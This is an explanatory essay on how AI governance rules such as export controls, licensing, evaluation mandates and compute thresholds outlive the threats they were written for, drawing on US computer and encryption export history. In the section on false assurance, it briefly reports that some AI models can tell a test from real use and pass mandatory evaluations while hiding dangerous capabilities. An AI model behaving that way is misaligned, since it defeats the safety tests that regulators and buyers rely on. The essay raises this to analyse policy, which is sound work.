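# When AI rules outlive the risk they were written for: export controls, licensing, evaluations and incident reporting

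## How a rule comes to contain a theory of the threat

AI governance is the set of laws, official policies and company commitments used to limit the harm artificial intelligence can do. Much of it now deals with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Governments rely mainly on four kinds of tool. Export controls restrict what firms may send abroad. Licensing requires a firm to get permission before it acts. Evaluation mandates require developers to test their systems for dangerous abilities, and incident reporting rules require them to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. A governance instrument is a specific tool of any of these kinds, such as a single export licence or reporting rule.

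People who draft AI rules have to guess where the danger will appear, whether in a very large model, a shipped chip, a public release or an injury that somebody notices. AI has been changing faster than legislatures amend statutes, so a rule can stay in force after the danger has moved elsewhere. Sometimes the old rule does nothing about the new danger, and sometimes it also starts to cause harm itself. Knowing what a rule consists of helps to tell these outcomes apart.

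### The parts of a rule

Suppose a country passes this (invented) law:

> A company that trains an AI model with more than a set amount of computation must, before offering it to the public, test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. A company that skips the test pays a fine of up to 5% of its yearly revenue.

The amount of computation is the trigger, the measurable condition that brings a model, company or event under a rule. The company that trains the model is the regulated party. Public release is the chokepoint, a stage that harm must pass through and an authority can control. The company's duty is to run the test, and the sanction is a fine.

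Each of these parts rests on an assumption about the threat. The drafters must have chosen computation because they could not measure danger directly and thought it rose with computation. Naming the company assumes that it has the power to prevent the harm and that regulators can locate it. Applying the rule at release makes sense only if a model does no damage while it sits inside the company. The duty treats danger as a kind of knowledge that a tester can elicit by asking and that hurts people only once someone acts on it. The fine can deter a firm with revenue to lose, but it means very little to a hobbyist or a foreign intelligence service.

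Together these beliefs form a threat model, which is an account of who could cause harm, with what, by what route, and where someone can stop them. The invented law's threat model is roughly that an amateur with bad intentions asks a big company's newest chatbot for help with a pathogen, and the company can prevent that by checking the chatbot first. The law does not state this threat model, so a reader has to reconstruct it from the law's parts.

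Policy scholars noticed this long before AI. *Understanding Public Policy through Its Instruments* calls every instrument "a condensed form of knowledge about social control" and adds that instruments have effects of their own, whatever their makers intended. Majone argued in *Policies as Theories* (1980) that even the vocabulary of policy is theoretical. Statisticians construct inflation and unemployment through definition and convention, though both seem directly observable. "Frontier model" and "AI incident" are constructed in the same way.

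Majone also offered an explanation for why policies last, based on the work of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. A policy has a core of commitments that its participants agree to leave alone, surrounded by a belt of administrative detail that they adjust all the time. His example was Britain's National Health Service, where people argue endlessly over particular charges but the principle that care goes to those who need it has not changed. On this account, a regulator could revise the computation figure in the invented law every year without once checking whether computation still tracks danger, so the rule could be out of date despite regular updates.

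A rule also rests on more beliefs about the threat than it appears to. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which collects the conclusions of an expert workshop, lists some that go into any estimate of AI misuse: how often attackers try a given scenario, how much expertise each step demands, how well defences work, and how far an AI's abilities turn into practical help. Analysts fix these assumptions when they build the risk model, and any of them can later stop being true. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes two ways in which plans built on a forecast fail when the future is deeply uncertain. Either the parties cannot agree on the forecast and nothing happens, or they agree and grow overconfident, and the plan fails when events turn out differently.

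The same dissection works on the four real kinds of instrument, although each has many variants and a table has to simplify.

| Instrument | Who causes harm, and with what | Route | Where an authority can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls | A foreign rival that cannot make the advanced technology itself | Controlled goods cross a border and the rival builds or runs powerful AI with them | At the exporter, before shipment |
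| Licensing | A developer with a dangerous product | The developer releases the product to the public | At the decision to release |
| Evaluation mandates | A model with a dangerous ability, and usually a person who would misuse it | The ability exists before release and appears when testers look for it | In the developer's testing, before deployment |
| Incident reporting | A system that fails, or that someone misuses | A visible harm that people can trace to the system, with more of the same to follow | After the first harm, before the next |

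Incident reporting has the most optimistic threat model of the four, since it requires a first accident small enough to learn from.

### What a model is, and what surrounds it

A modern AI model is a program that learns from data and stores what it learns in a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them has the model.

Training sets a model's weights, and its size is usually stated as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers have used these counts as regulatory triggers, with 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Running the finished model is called inference, and the computation this takes is inference compute. Developers have found that a model does much better on hard problems if it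 can use more computation on intermediate steps before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to this technique. The same weights can therefore perform better or worse depending on how much inference compute the operator uses, and a count of training operations doesn't measure this difference.

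Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student can come close to the teacher's performance with much less computation.

Scaffolding is the software around a model that provides its tools, memory, standing instructions and permissions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as the layer that mediates between the model and the outside world and structures its reasoning and planning. A language model alone only produces text. If a developer gives it a scaffold with a web browser, a payment account and a loop that keeps it working until it finishes, it becomes an agent, which is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems.

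### Three shifts

Three changes in AI put the most strain on existing threat models.

One change is the move toward agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deployment of agents rose sharply during 2025 and kept rising into 2026, and that agents are becoming more autonomous. An agent can do harm through its own actions, without a malicious person acting on its answers. It can also do harm before any release, because a developer may put it to work inside the company, a practice called internal deployment. The test in the invented law would then examine the model's answers rather than the agent's actions, and would come too late to prevent harm during internal deployment. How far a model's answers predict an agent's conduct is still an open empirical question. *Questionnaire Responses* calls the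 inference unsubstantiated, since an agent differs from a bare model in its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation on 750 embodied tasks (ones in which the system controls a body, physical or simulated) where the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of underlying model. This also suggests that a model's answers may not predict an agent's conduct, though the evidence covers only one kind of task.

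The second change is the move toward open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model cannot recall it or monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards fairly easily. Open-weight models have existed for some time, but they are now closer to the best closed models. The Singapore document puts them 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the capability. Under the invented law, the company remains responsible for a model it no longer controls, and a person who retrains that model for harm may never meet the law's trigger.

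The third is algorithmic efficiency, meaning progress that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for some fixed ability halves every *h* years, then after *t* years it is

$$C(t) = C_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

where *C₀* is the amount needed at the start. Take a halving time of one year, purely for illustration. A law that sets its trigger exactly at *C₀* would, three years later, miss models that have the ability its drafters feared and that took an eighth of the computation to train. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists two further sources of erosion. Distillation can keep a capable model under the threshold entirely, and extra inference compute can change a model's risk without adding any training compute at all.

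These shifts can also happen together. Somebody could download a small model distilled from a large one, retrain it, wrap it in a scaffold and run it on rented machines. The model would fall below the trigger. Its operator would not be a company, and would have no product launch at which an inspector could step in and no revenue to fine. Even if the duty applied, it would produce a report on the model's answers to questions about pathogens.

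### Gaps and liabilities

If someone uses that small agent to break into a bank, the invented law has a gap: it misses a new risk. It may still do useful work on large chatbots, and repealing it would make nobody safer. A liability is a rule that now does net harm or blocks better protection. (The word has nothing to do here with legal liability, the duty to pay for damage.) Let *P* be the harm a rule still prevents, *C* what it costs, including any harm it causes, and *D* the value of the better protection that would exist if the rule were out of the way. The rule is a liability when

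$$C + D > P.$$

Nobody can estimate these numbers with much confidence. *P* is especially uncertain for rare disasters, because when one does not happen, there is no record of why. In practice, the judgement has to rest on identifying a mechanism by which the rule does harm, and there are five main ones.

The simplest case is cost without protection, where *P* shrinks and *C* stays the same. Computing gets cheaper over time, so a fixed compute threshold gradually covers ordinary firms, which then file safety plans for models that no longer worry anyone. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this a central complaint against compute triggers. Mengesha adds that triggers that go off without cause lose credibility and create political pressure to relax the standard.

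False assurance does more damage because it changes what other people do. A model that can distinguish a test from real use might pass its mandatory evaluation, and a hospital that buys it might then drop its own checks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say that such models have become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a defeated control can create a false sense of security and so delay stronger controls. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, suggests that the firms best at compliance may also be the best at managing appearances. That is plausible, but the paper argues it from the theory of complex systems and offers no measurements.

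Rules can also push activity toward routes that nobody controls. A researcher whom a licensing office turns away from a monitored commercial model can download an open-weight one and use it unmonitored. Ball and Ramakrishnan see similar pressures on developers. A compute trigger rewards a company for keeping its models just below the line, and a trigger tied to dangerous properties would reward it for not investigating those properties. This differs from a gap because the rule itself moves some work out of the sight of authorities and vendors.

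Fourth, a rule can obstruct defenders. According to the Singapore document, new AI capabilities have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%, so a rule that delays access for its maintainers leaves known kinds of vulnerabilities open. Whether the delay does net harm depends on who else can get the capability. Holding it back also slows attackers while only one company has it, but once a comparable open-weight model is released, the restriction slows only the people who comply.

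An old rule ties up staff, money and political attention. An agency whose few engineers spend their days verifying the size of training runs has nobody left to study agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about this, given how little technical expertise governments have. Mengesha finds a similar imbalance in leading AI developers' own safety policies, which concentrate on prevention and neglect how companies and governments would coordinate once prevention fails. Firms that gain from an obsolete rule also have a reason to defend it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that efforts to keep or recreate a regulatory bottleneck could concentrate the industry and lead to rent-seeking and regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms come to steer the regulator.

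### The case for precise rules

A supporter of precise rules can accept nearly all of this and still object that an enforceable rule has to specify something an inspector can check, and that whatever it specifies will reflect a belief about the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who want to abandon compute triggers, object to compute in particular and concede that "the law uses proxies all the time".

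Precision also has large benefits. A company can work out in advance whether the rule applies to it, and everyone outside the definition can carry on as before. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, criticises risk-based regulation but reports that its proponents defend it on these grounds, arguing that sorting systems by risk lets authorities deal with the gravest dangers and leave the rest alone. Compute triggers had this benefit in their early years, when they applied to a handful of big companies and not to users.

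Looser triggers also cause problems. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, attached duties to AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on matters such as access to employment, and it defined a decision very broadly. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer that merely advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A trigger such as "dangerous models" would be worse still, since experts do not agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them. Waiting for them to agree can leave society exposed, but acting early can entrench measures that do not work, a problem Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the evidence dilemma.

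On the other side, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that tailoring rules to a technology can make the law less adaptable and less coherent, and that premature regulation may lock in early designs. Each position is probably right about some rules. A speed limit is as precise as a compute threshold, but it has aged well because the physics of collisions has not changed. The amount of computation behind a given AI capability changes within a few years, about as long as it can take to amend a statute. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore attach duties to companies that spend above some large sum on AI research (they use $1 billion a year as an illustration), because the list of such companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models. That seems right for now, but spending is still a proxy, and relying on it assumes that serious danger will keep coming from firms with very large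 budgets.

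## An earlier case: US export limits on computers and encryption

From the 1940s onward the United States controlled exports of dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses. Two of those controls, on fast computers and on encryption, fell far behind the technology in the 1990s. Enough time has passed to see what harm each did, how it was fixed and how long that took. A later control on hacking tools had a different fault, a definition that was too broad from the start.

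### Fast computers

Before the 1990s the world had only a few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them. A hostile government that obtained one could use it to simulate nuclear explosions or design weapons. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) describes the controls of that period as fairly simple, because officials had only one kind of product to watch. From 1984 the United States and Japan, the other main maker, coordinated their sales of the ten or so fastest machines. Foreign buyers might have to accept 24-hour surveillance of the computer.

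*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, set out the threat model in three premises. The first is that some problems of great importance to national security need very fast computers. The second is that some countries of concern have the scientists and military programmes to work on those problems. The third is that the computers have features that let governments control them. If either of the first two fails, the control has no purpose, and if the third fails, nobody can enforce it. The study judged that all three held during the Cold War.

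The export limits used a speed rating in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which Commerce adopted in 1991. Manufacturers calculated it from the machine's design, without running a program. They took the peak rate of each processor, gave less credit to processors that handled shorter numbers, and combined the results into one figure. This had the advantage that a regulator could check the calculation on paper. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report from the US Congress's audit agency, found that the rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored factors such as how quickly it could fetch data from memory. Experts who met in 1997 had already found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

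In 1991 the United States and Japan set the line for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS. Ordinary products crossed it almost at once. On Bill Clinton's first visit to Silicon Valley after his election, an employee of Silicon Graphics challenged him to lift the limits because her company was now building workstations that exceeded them. By 2004 a new desktop computer rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, which is thirty to sixty times the 1991 definition of a supercomputer. The government responded by raising the number, and these were the main steps:

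| Date of decision | Level in MTOPS | What the level governed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer, agreed with Japan |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Licences for countries such as China and Russia |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military | Same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Same |
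| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Same |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in about eight years, doubling roughly every ten months. In Majone's terms, officials kept adjusting the belt of administrative detail but did not change the core belief that a single machine's rating shows how dangerous its sale would be.

Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to test that belief. Let *L* be the performance that anyone can already get, whatever the government does, and *U* the lowest performance above *L* that an important military application requires. A threshold *T* makes sense only if

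$$L < T \le U.$$

In mid-1995 they put *L* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and found clusters of military applications starting at about 7,000 and 10,000, which left a usable window. But they expected *L* to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On their figures, the window would close for both clusters within a few years, and they asked for a fresh analysis at least every twelve months. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) still found the controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past".

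GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) doubted that *L* was so high. It objected that the Stanford team had no empirical evidence that these machines were uncontrollable and had set only vague criteria, such as saying that tracking becomes hard somewhere between 200 and several thousand units sold. GAO also found that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers that were not subject to restrictions. These criticisms of the study were fair, but they did not justify keeping the control, because buyers had another way to get computing power.

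That other way was clustering, in which a user links many cheap computers to work on one problem. GAO reported that by 2000 people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the licence limit stood at 28,000. One of them was at a research centre in India, a country on the restricted list. The 70,000 figure probably overstates the clusters' performance. GAO warned that adding up the ratings of linked machines is inaccurate because it leaves out the time they spend passing work to each other, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster cannot match a single machine of the same rating. Even so, GAO called a system that controlled individual machines "ineffective".

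### Was the computer rule a liability?

The computer rule did some harm by giving false assurance. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned in 2000 that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". The rule also took up officials' time, because a 1998 defence law required them to inspect computers above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to countries such as China. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections. The backlog included machines no longer advanced enough to control, while China was refusing access to some of the advanced computers that did matter. According to GAO's *Computer Export Controls*, the government approved 4,092 computers for sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, and only 141 of them needed a licence.

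The evidence that the rule was purely a liability is weaker than the computer industry suggested. McLoughlin and Fergusson put the value of all 2004 licence applications for computer equipment, technology and software going to China at $35 million, compared with $780 million in American computer exports to China. The $35 million leaves out sales that firms never attempted, but it does not suggest a crippled industry. The rule also still served a security purpose. IBM's East European and Asian subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million over 17 computers that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and the Energy Department concluded in 1998 that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme in particular. The rule seems to have been a liability for machines that anyone could buy or assemble, but still useful for the few most powerful ones.

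The government was slow to reform its supercomputer thresholds. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed thresholds obsolete, and in 2000 GAO recommended that the government convene experts to find something better, but Commerce did not do so until 2004. Congress had made change harder with the 1998 law, which required the president to justify a new threshold in writing and then wait before part of it took effect. Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls but had to keep them because of that law, and in 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it.

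A new metric, Adjusted Peak Performance, finally replaced MTOPS in April 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gives the formula as

$$\mathrm{APP} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i R_i$$

where *R* is the number of high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic operations that processor *i* can perform per second, in trillions. The weight *W* is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for everything else. The unit is the weighted teraflop, or WT. The new licence limit for China and similar countries was 0.75 WT.

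In the guide's examples, an ordinary AMD processor of the time performed 0.0052 trillion operations per second and scored 0.00156 WT. A Cray machine containing 4,096 of them on a purpose-built network scored about 6.4 WT, far above the limit. The same 4,096 processors in 1,024 ordinary four-processor servers connected by Ethernet scored 0.00624 WT, because the formula counted only one server. The metric therefore left clusters uncontrolled and reserved the rule for proprietary machines that only a few firms could supply. Officials stopped pretending to control the rest. This reduced the harm from false assurance but left the gap open, which was arguably the best result available.

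Officials did not justify the new number much better than the old ones. The 2002 increase had rested on a forecast that 32-processor servers would soon be widely available, but when GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report, it found only one that made them (*Export Controls*, 2002). Four years later, GAO could not determine why the agencies had chosen 0.75 WT (*President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*, 2006). It also noted that 28 of 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002 could now be exported without a licence. Regulators who loosen a rule based on a forecast can therefore remove protection too early, while it is still useful.

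### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so every extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many.

Until 1996 American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and a company needed the State Department's permission to export it. Officials expected foreign governments and criminals to use American software to hide their communications from American intelligence, and believed that controls at the border could prevent this. From 1992 the department gave quick approval to mass-market products with 40-bit keys, so Netscape offered a 128-bit edition of its web browser in America and a 40-bit edition elsewhere. In 1995 a French student broke the encryption of a 40-bit session in eight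 days using idle computers.

People abroad could get strong encryption despite the export limits. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released his email encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies spread across the internet. Federal investigators examined whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him. The government also tried to build its own access into encryption products. In 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would have strongly encrypted telephone calls while federal agencies held copies of the keys. Buyers showed little interest, and a researcher soon found a way around the mechanism that gave agencies access.

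In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, attributes this to a recognition that nobody can contain published mathematics. That explains the direction of policy, but officials were still trying to control encryption, and the new rules let companies export 56-bit products on condition that they worked on giving authorities a way to recover keys. In 1998 a purpose-built machine cracked a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the government largely dropped its limits on key length for commercial products, subject to a review.

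The encryption limits followed a similar course to the computer limits and ended more quickly, but they had changed the products themselves. To sell abroad, companies had built deliberately weak "export-grade" modes into the software that secures web connections, and programmers left those modes in place after the law no longer required them. In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit them.

FREAK, an attack disclosed in March, exploited the 512-bit limit that the old export rules had placed on public keys. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two sides use a long public key to agree on a secret one. An attacker on the network between them could alter the browser's opening message to request the export-grade version. Many servers still supported it and answered with a 512-bit key, which some browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could then break the key with several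 hours of rented computing, for about $100, and read the traffic. Servers often reused the same key, so breaking one could expose many connections. The vulnerable sites included the public website of the National Security Agency, which runs American electronic surveillance.

Logjam followed in May. It applied the same trick to another method of agreeing on keys, and because it exploited a weakness in the protocol, even browsers without the FREAK bug were vulnerable. The researchers estimated that it affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number, and after a week of preliminary calculation on that number, the team could break an individual connection in about a minute.

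Neither flaw led to any widely reported theft, so the damage that can be shown is the exposure itself and the work of patching browsers and servers. The export limits still clearly meet the inequality that defines a liability, because the protection *P* had fallen to zero by 2000 and the cost *C* continued for another fifteen years. The limits did harm by obstructing defenders, and the harm reached Americans too, since their browsers and servers ran the same code. Changing the law took most of a decade. Software companies then needed only weeks or months to fix the worst of the remaining problem once somebody had noticed it.

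### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary forum of about forty countries that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members agreed to control "intrusion software", after reports that companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The threat was plausible, and the sellers were identifiable firms that controls could target. The definition was a problem because it described what such software does, such as evading monitoring tools or getting past a computer's protections to extract data, and security researchers write code that does the same things to find and fix weaknesses.

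The United States left these controls out of its general update and proposed a separate rule in 2015. Researchers and companies objected strongly because the proposal covered ordinary penetration testing, in which a firm pays experts to attack its own systems. As Cody recounts, the Commerce Department had to withdraw it. Delay does more harm here than in shipping computers, because a researcher who finds a flaw often needs to tell a vendor in another country within days. In December 2017, the Wassenaar members revised the text to exempt technical exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyberattacks. The American version came out in 2021 and took effect in 2022, with its own exception for most defensive work. The international wording took four years to repair, and the United States had no rule in force for more than eight. During that time, the surveillance firms were not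 subject to the American control that the agreement intended.

The harm in this case came from obstructing defenders, and the fix was to exempt an activity based on its purpose. Changing a threshold would not have helped, because attackers and defenders use the same techniques at every level of skill.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases differ from AI in ways that affect which lessons carry over. The computer controls failed at the low end of the market because users could replace one restricted machine with many unrestricted ones at modest cost. Whether something similar is true of AI hardware today is a factual question. Cody, who is sceptical of software controls, accepts that limits on chipmaking equipment have slowed China. Current chip controls also target a much narrower supply chain than the one that produced personal computers.

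Encryption is a closer match for an open-weight model than for one its developer keeps private, for which it is a poor match. Other people could read the mathematics in Zimmermann's program and write it again. Rebuilding a leading AI model from a published paper takes a great deal of computing power, data and skill, so an authority has more time to act before the knowledge becomes common. Encryption also mostly protects the people who use it, whereas a capable model can help an attacker directly, so the case for lifting controls on models is less one-sided. FREAK and Logjam arose because the government had pushed companies into weakening their products. A rule that only requires a developer to file a report leaves no such weakness in the software, though a rule that required special access to models or deliberately weaker versions of defensive tools might.

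The evidence on whether the computer controls slowed any country's weapons programme is largely secret, and GAO found that the executive branch had loosened them in 1996 without analysing the threat. Most surviving records, such as licence counts and inspection backlogs, show the burdens of the controls rather than the protection they gave, so the evidence will tend to make the controls look worse than they were.

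## Rules triggered by the size of a training run

The MTOPS limits were based on how fast a single computer could work. In 2023 governments began to write AI rules based on training compute, which is the total number of operations in a training run, regardless of how fast the machines are.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

In pretraining, the stage of development that used to take nearly all the computation, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Researchers found that its average prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably as compute rises, a regularity known as a scaling law. A model with lower loss has usually done better at other tasks too, and a more capable model can give a malicious user more help or do more damage when it fails. The argument for basing rules on training compute therefore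 links compute to loss, loss to capability and capability to harm, but only the first link rests on a measured law.

Compute also had practical advantages, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts and calculate it before release. A cloud company that rents out the machines can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. Training costs rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. A developer that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will normally get a weaker model.

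Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main thresholds that governments have enacted:

| Rule | Line | Duties above the line | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequences) | Report the training run to the government, with security and risk measures | In effect October 2023 to January 2025, then revoked |
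| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Evaluate the model and test it for misuse, among other duties | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish safety information, report incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Enacted in 2025 |

The compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds equalled about 20 months of growth.

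The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, an early critic of the approach, called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in 2024 (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misdescribed the laws, which mostly used compute to decide whom to examine. They accepted that the relationship would change but thought it might do so gradually. Hooker has turned out to be closer to right about the speed of that change.

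### Cheaper routes to the same capability

The formula given earlier for algorithmic efficiency also shows how long a fixed threshold lasts. If the compute needed for some capability halves every *h* years, the time it takes to fall by a factor *F* is

$$t = h \log_2 F.$$

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every 12 months, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 3.3 years (log₂ 10). A developer could then build a model with the ability that California's legislators had in mind with a tenth of the compute that triggers their law.

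That rate is only illustrative, and most current estimates are faster. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of a tenfold fall per year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and gets 60-fold from a weighted average or 16-fold from the median.

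| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illustration above | 2x | 12 months | 40 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3x | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10x | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, median | 16x | 3 months | 10 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, weighted average | 60x | 2 months | 7 months |

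These numbers are much less certain than they look in the table. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, but argues that they describe quite different things. One is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and another is the *Price of Progress* figure, which is based on the cost of running models, not training them. Epoch AI adds that developers often keep their training compute secret and that benchmarks stop being useful too quickly to show long trends. One critic calculated that an earlier estimate, which assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, could be up to nine times too fast.

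How quickly small developers catch up also depends on where the gains come from. In one experiment, Transformers (the design behind current language models) were 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. The experiment stopped far below the scale of any frontier model, but if gains keep growing with scale, they go mostly to developers with large budgets, and a group with a few dozen chips catches up more slowly than the headline rate implies. Epoch AI's other possible explanation for the gains is better training data, including text written by stronger models, and that helps small developers a lot.

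Distillation is the clearest case of training compute understating a model's capabilities. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Most rules count the student's training and leave out the teacher's, as Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. The EU also counts the compute used to produce machine-written training data, while the American order did not. For Microsoft's phi-4 model, that compute was equal to about a quarter of the pretraining compute.

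### Capability that arrives after pretraining

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later stages usually added only about 1% more compute and developers repeated them so often that keeping a running total seemed impractical. This was sensible in 2024, but developers then began using reinforcement learning at scale, rewarding models for solving problems so that they learned to reason through them at length.

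Reasoning training produced very large gains per unit of compute. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers compared GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that they believe OpenAI built from it. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and they estimated that the extra training probably used less than 10% of the original pretraining compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with about a fifth of its base model's compute, and the model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 10% to 71%. So a developer could pretrain a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, use another 10% for reasoning training and stay just below the EU's threshold with a model far more capable than the drafters expected at that level of compute.

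By 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, so it couldn't remain a negligible share of total training compute for long. The EU's rules add it to the total, but this solves only part of the problem, because one operation of reasoning training may improve a model as much as many operations of pretraining, and nobody knows how many.

Inference compute raises a different difficulty because someone other than the developer may be using it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU's Act, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code of practice attach no duties to inference. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. The figures are illustrative, but it is well established that more inference can reduce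 the training compute a capability needs. Scaffolding can also improve a model without adding to its training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model a much better programmer by connecting it to files, tools and databases.

Decentralized training, in which developers spread a run over many sites, weakens the trigger by making the amount of compute used harder to check. Large data centres are easy to find and few companies own them, so officials had a manageable number of places to look. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), better methods now let big companies split a run between distant centres and let volunteers train a model together over the internet with nobody in charge. This is probably the smallest of the problems today. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found such projects growing about 20-fold a year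 but concluded that they were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. However, the compute needed to reach a given capability is falling, which brings it closer to what these projects can gather. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that thresholds on monitored clusters would have to keep coming down, and that the whole approach would probably fail if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

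### Too narrow and too wide

Growing training budgets are a reason to raise the threshold, whereas everything discussed so far favors lowering it. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimated that the compute used for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If ordinary developers' training compute grows fourfold a year, a firm that trains with 10^24 FLOP now will cross the EU's threshold in about 20 months and California's in a little over three years, perhaps with an ordinary customer-service model. Heim and Koessler foresaw both pressures, which a single threshold can't satisfy at once. They wrote that efficiency gives a reason to lower a threshold, while growing burdens on smaller firms, or evidence that the models in scope are fairly safe, give reasons to raise it.

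How far the rule is too broad depends on whether a model's danger is absolute or relative to current defences. A model that can talk an amateur through making a pathogen is about as dangerous in 2029 as in 2026, even if it is an ordinary product by then, so a threshold that catches ordinary firms may be catching the right ones. Hacking is at least partly different, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix vulnerabilities, which reduces the threat it poses. A compute threshold applies one figure to both kinds of danger.

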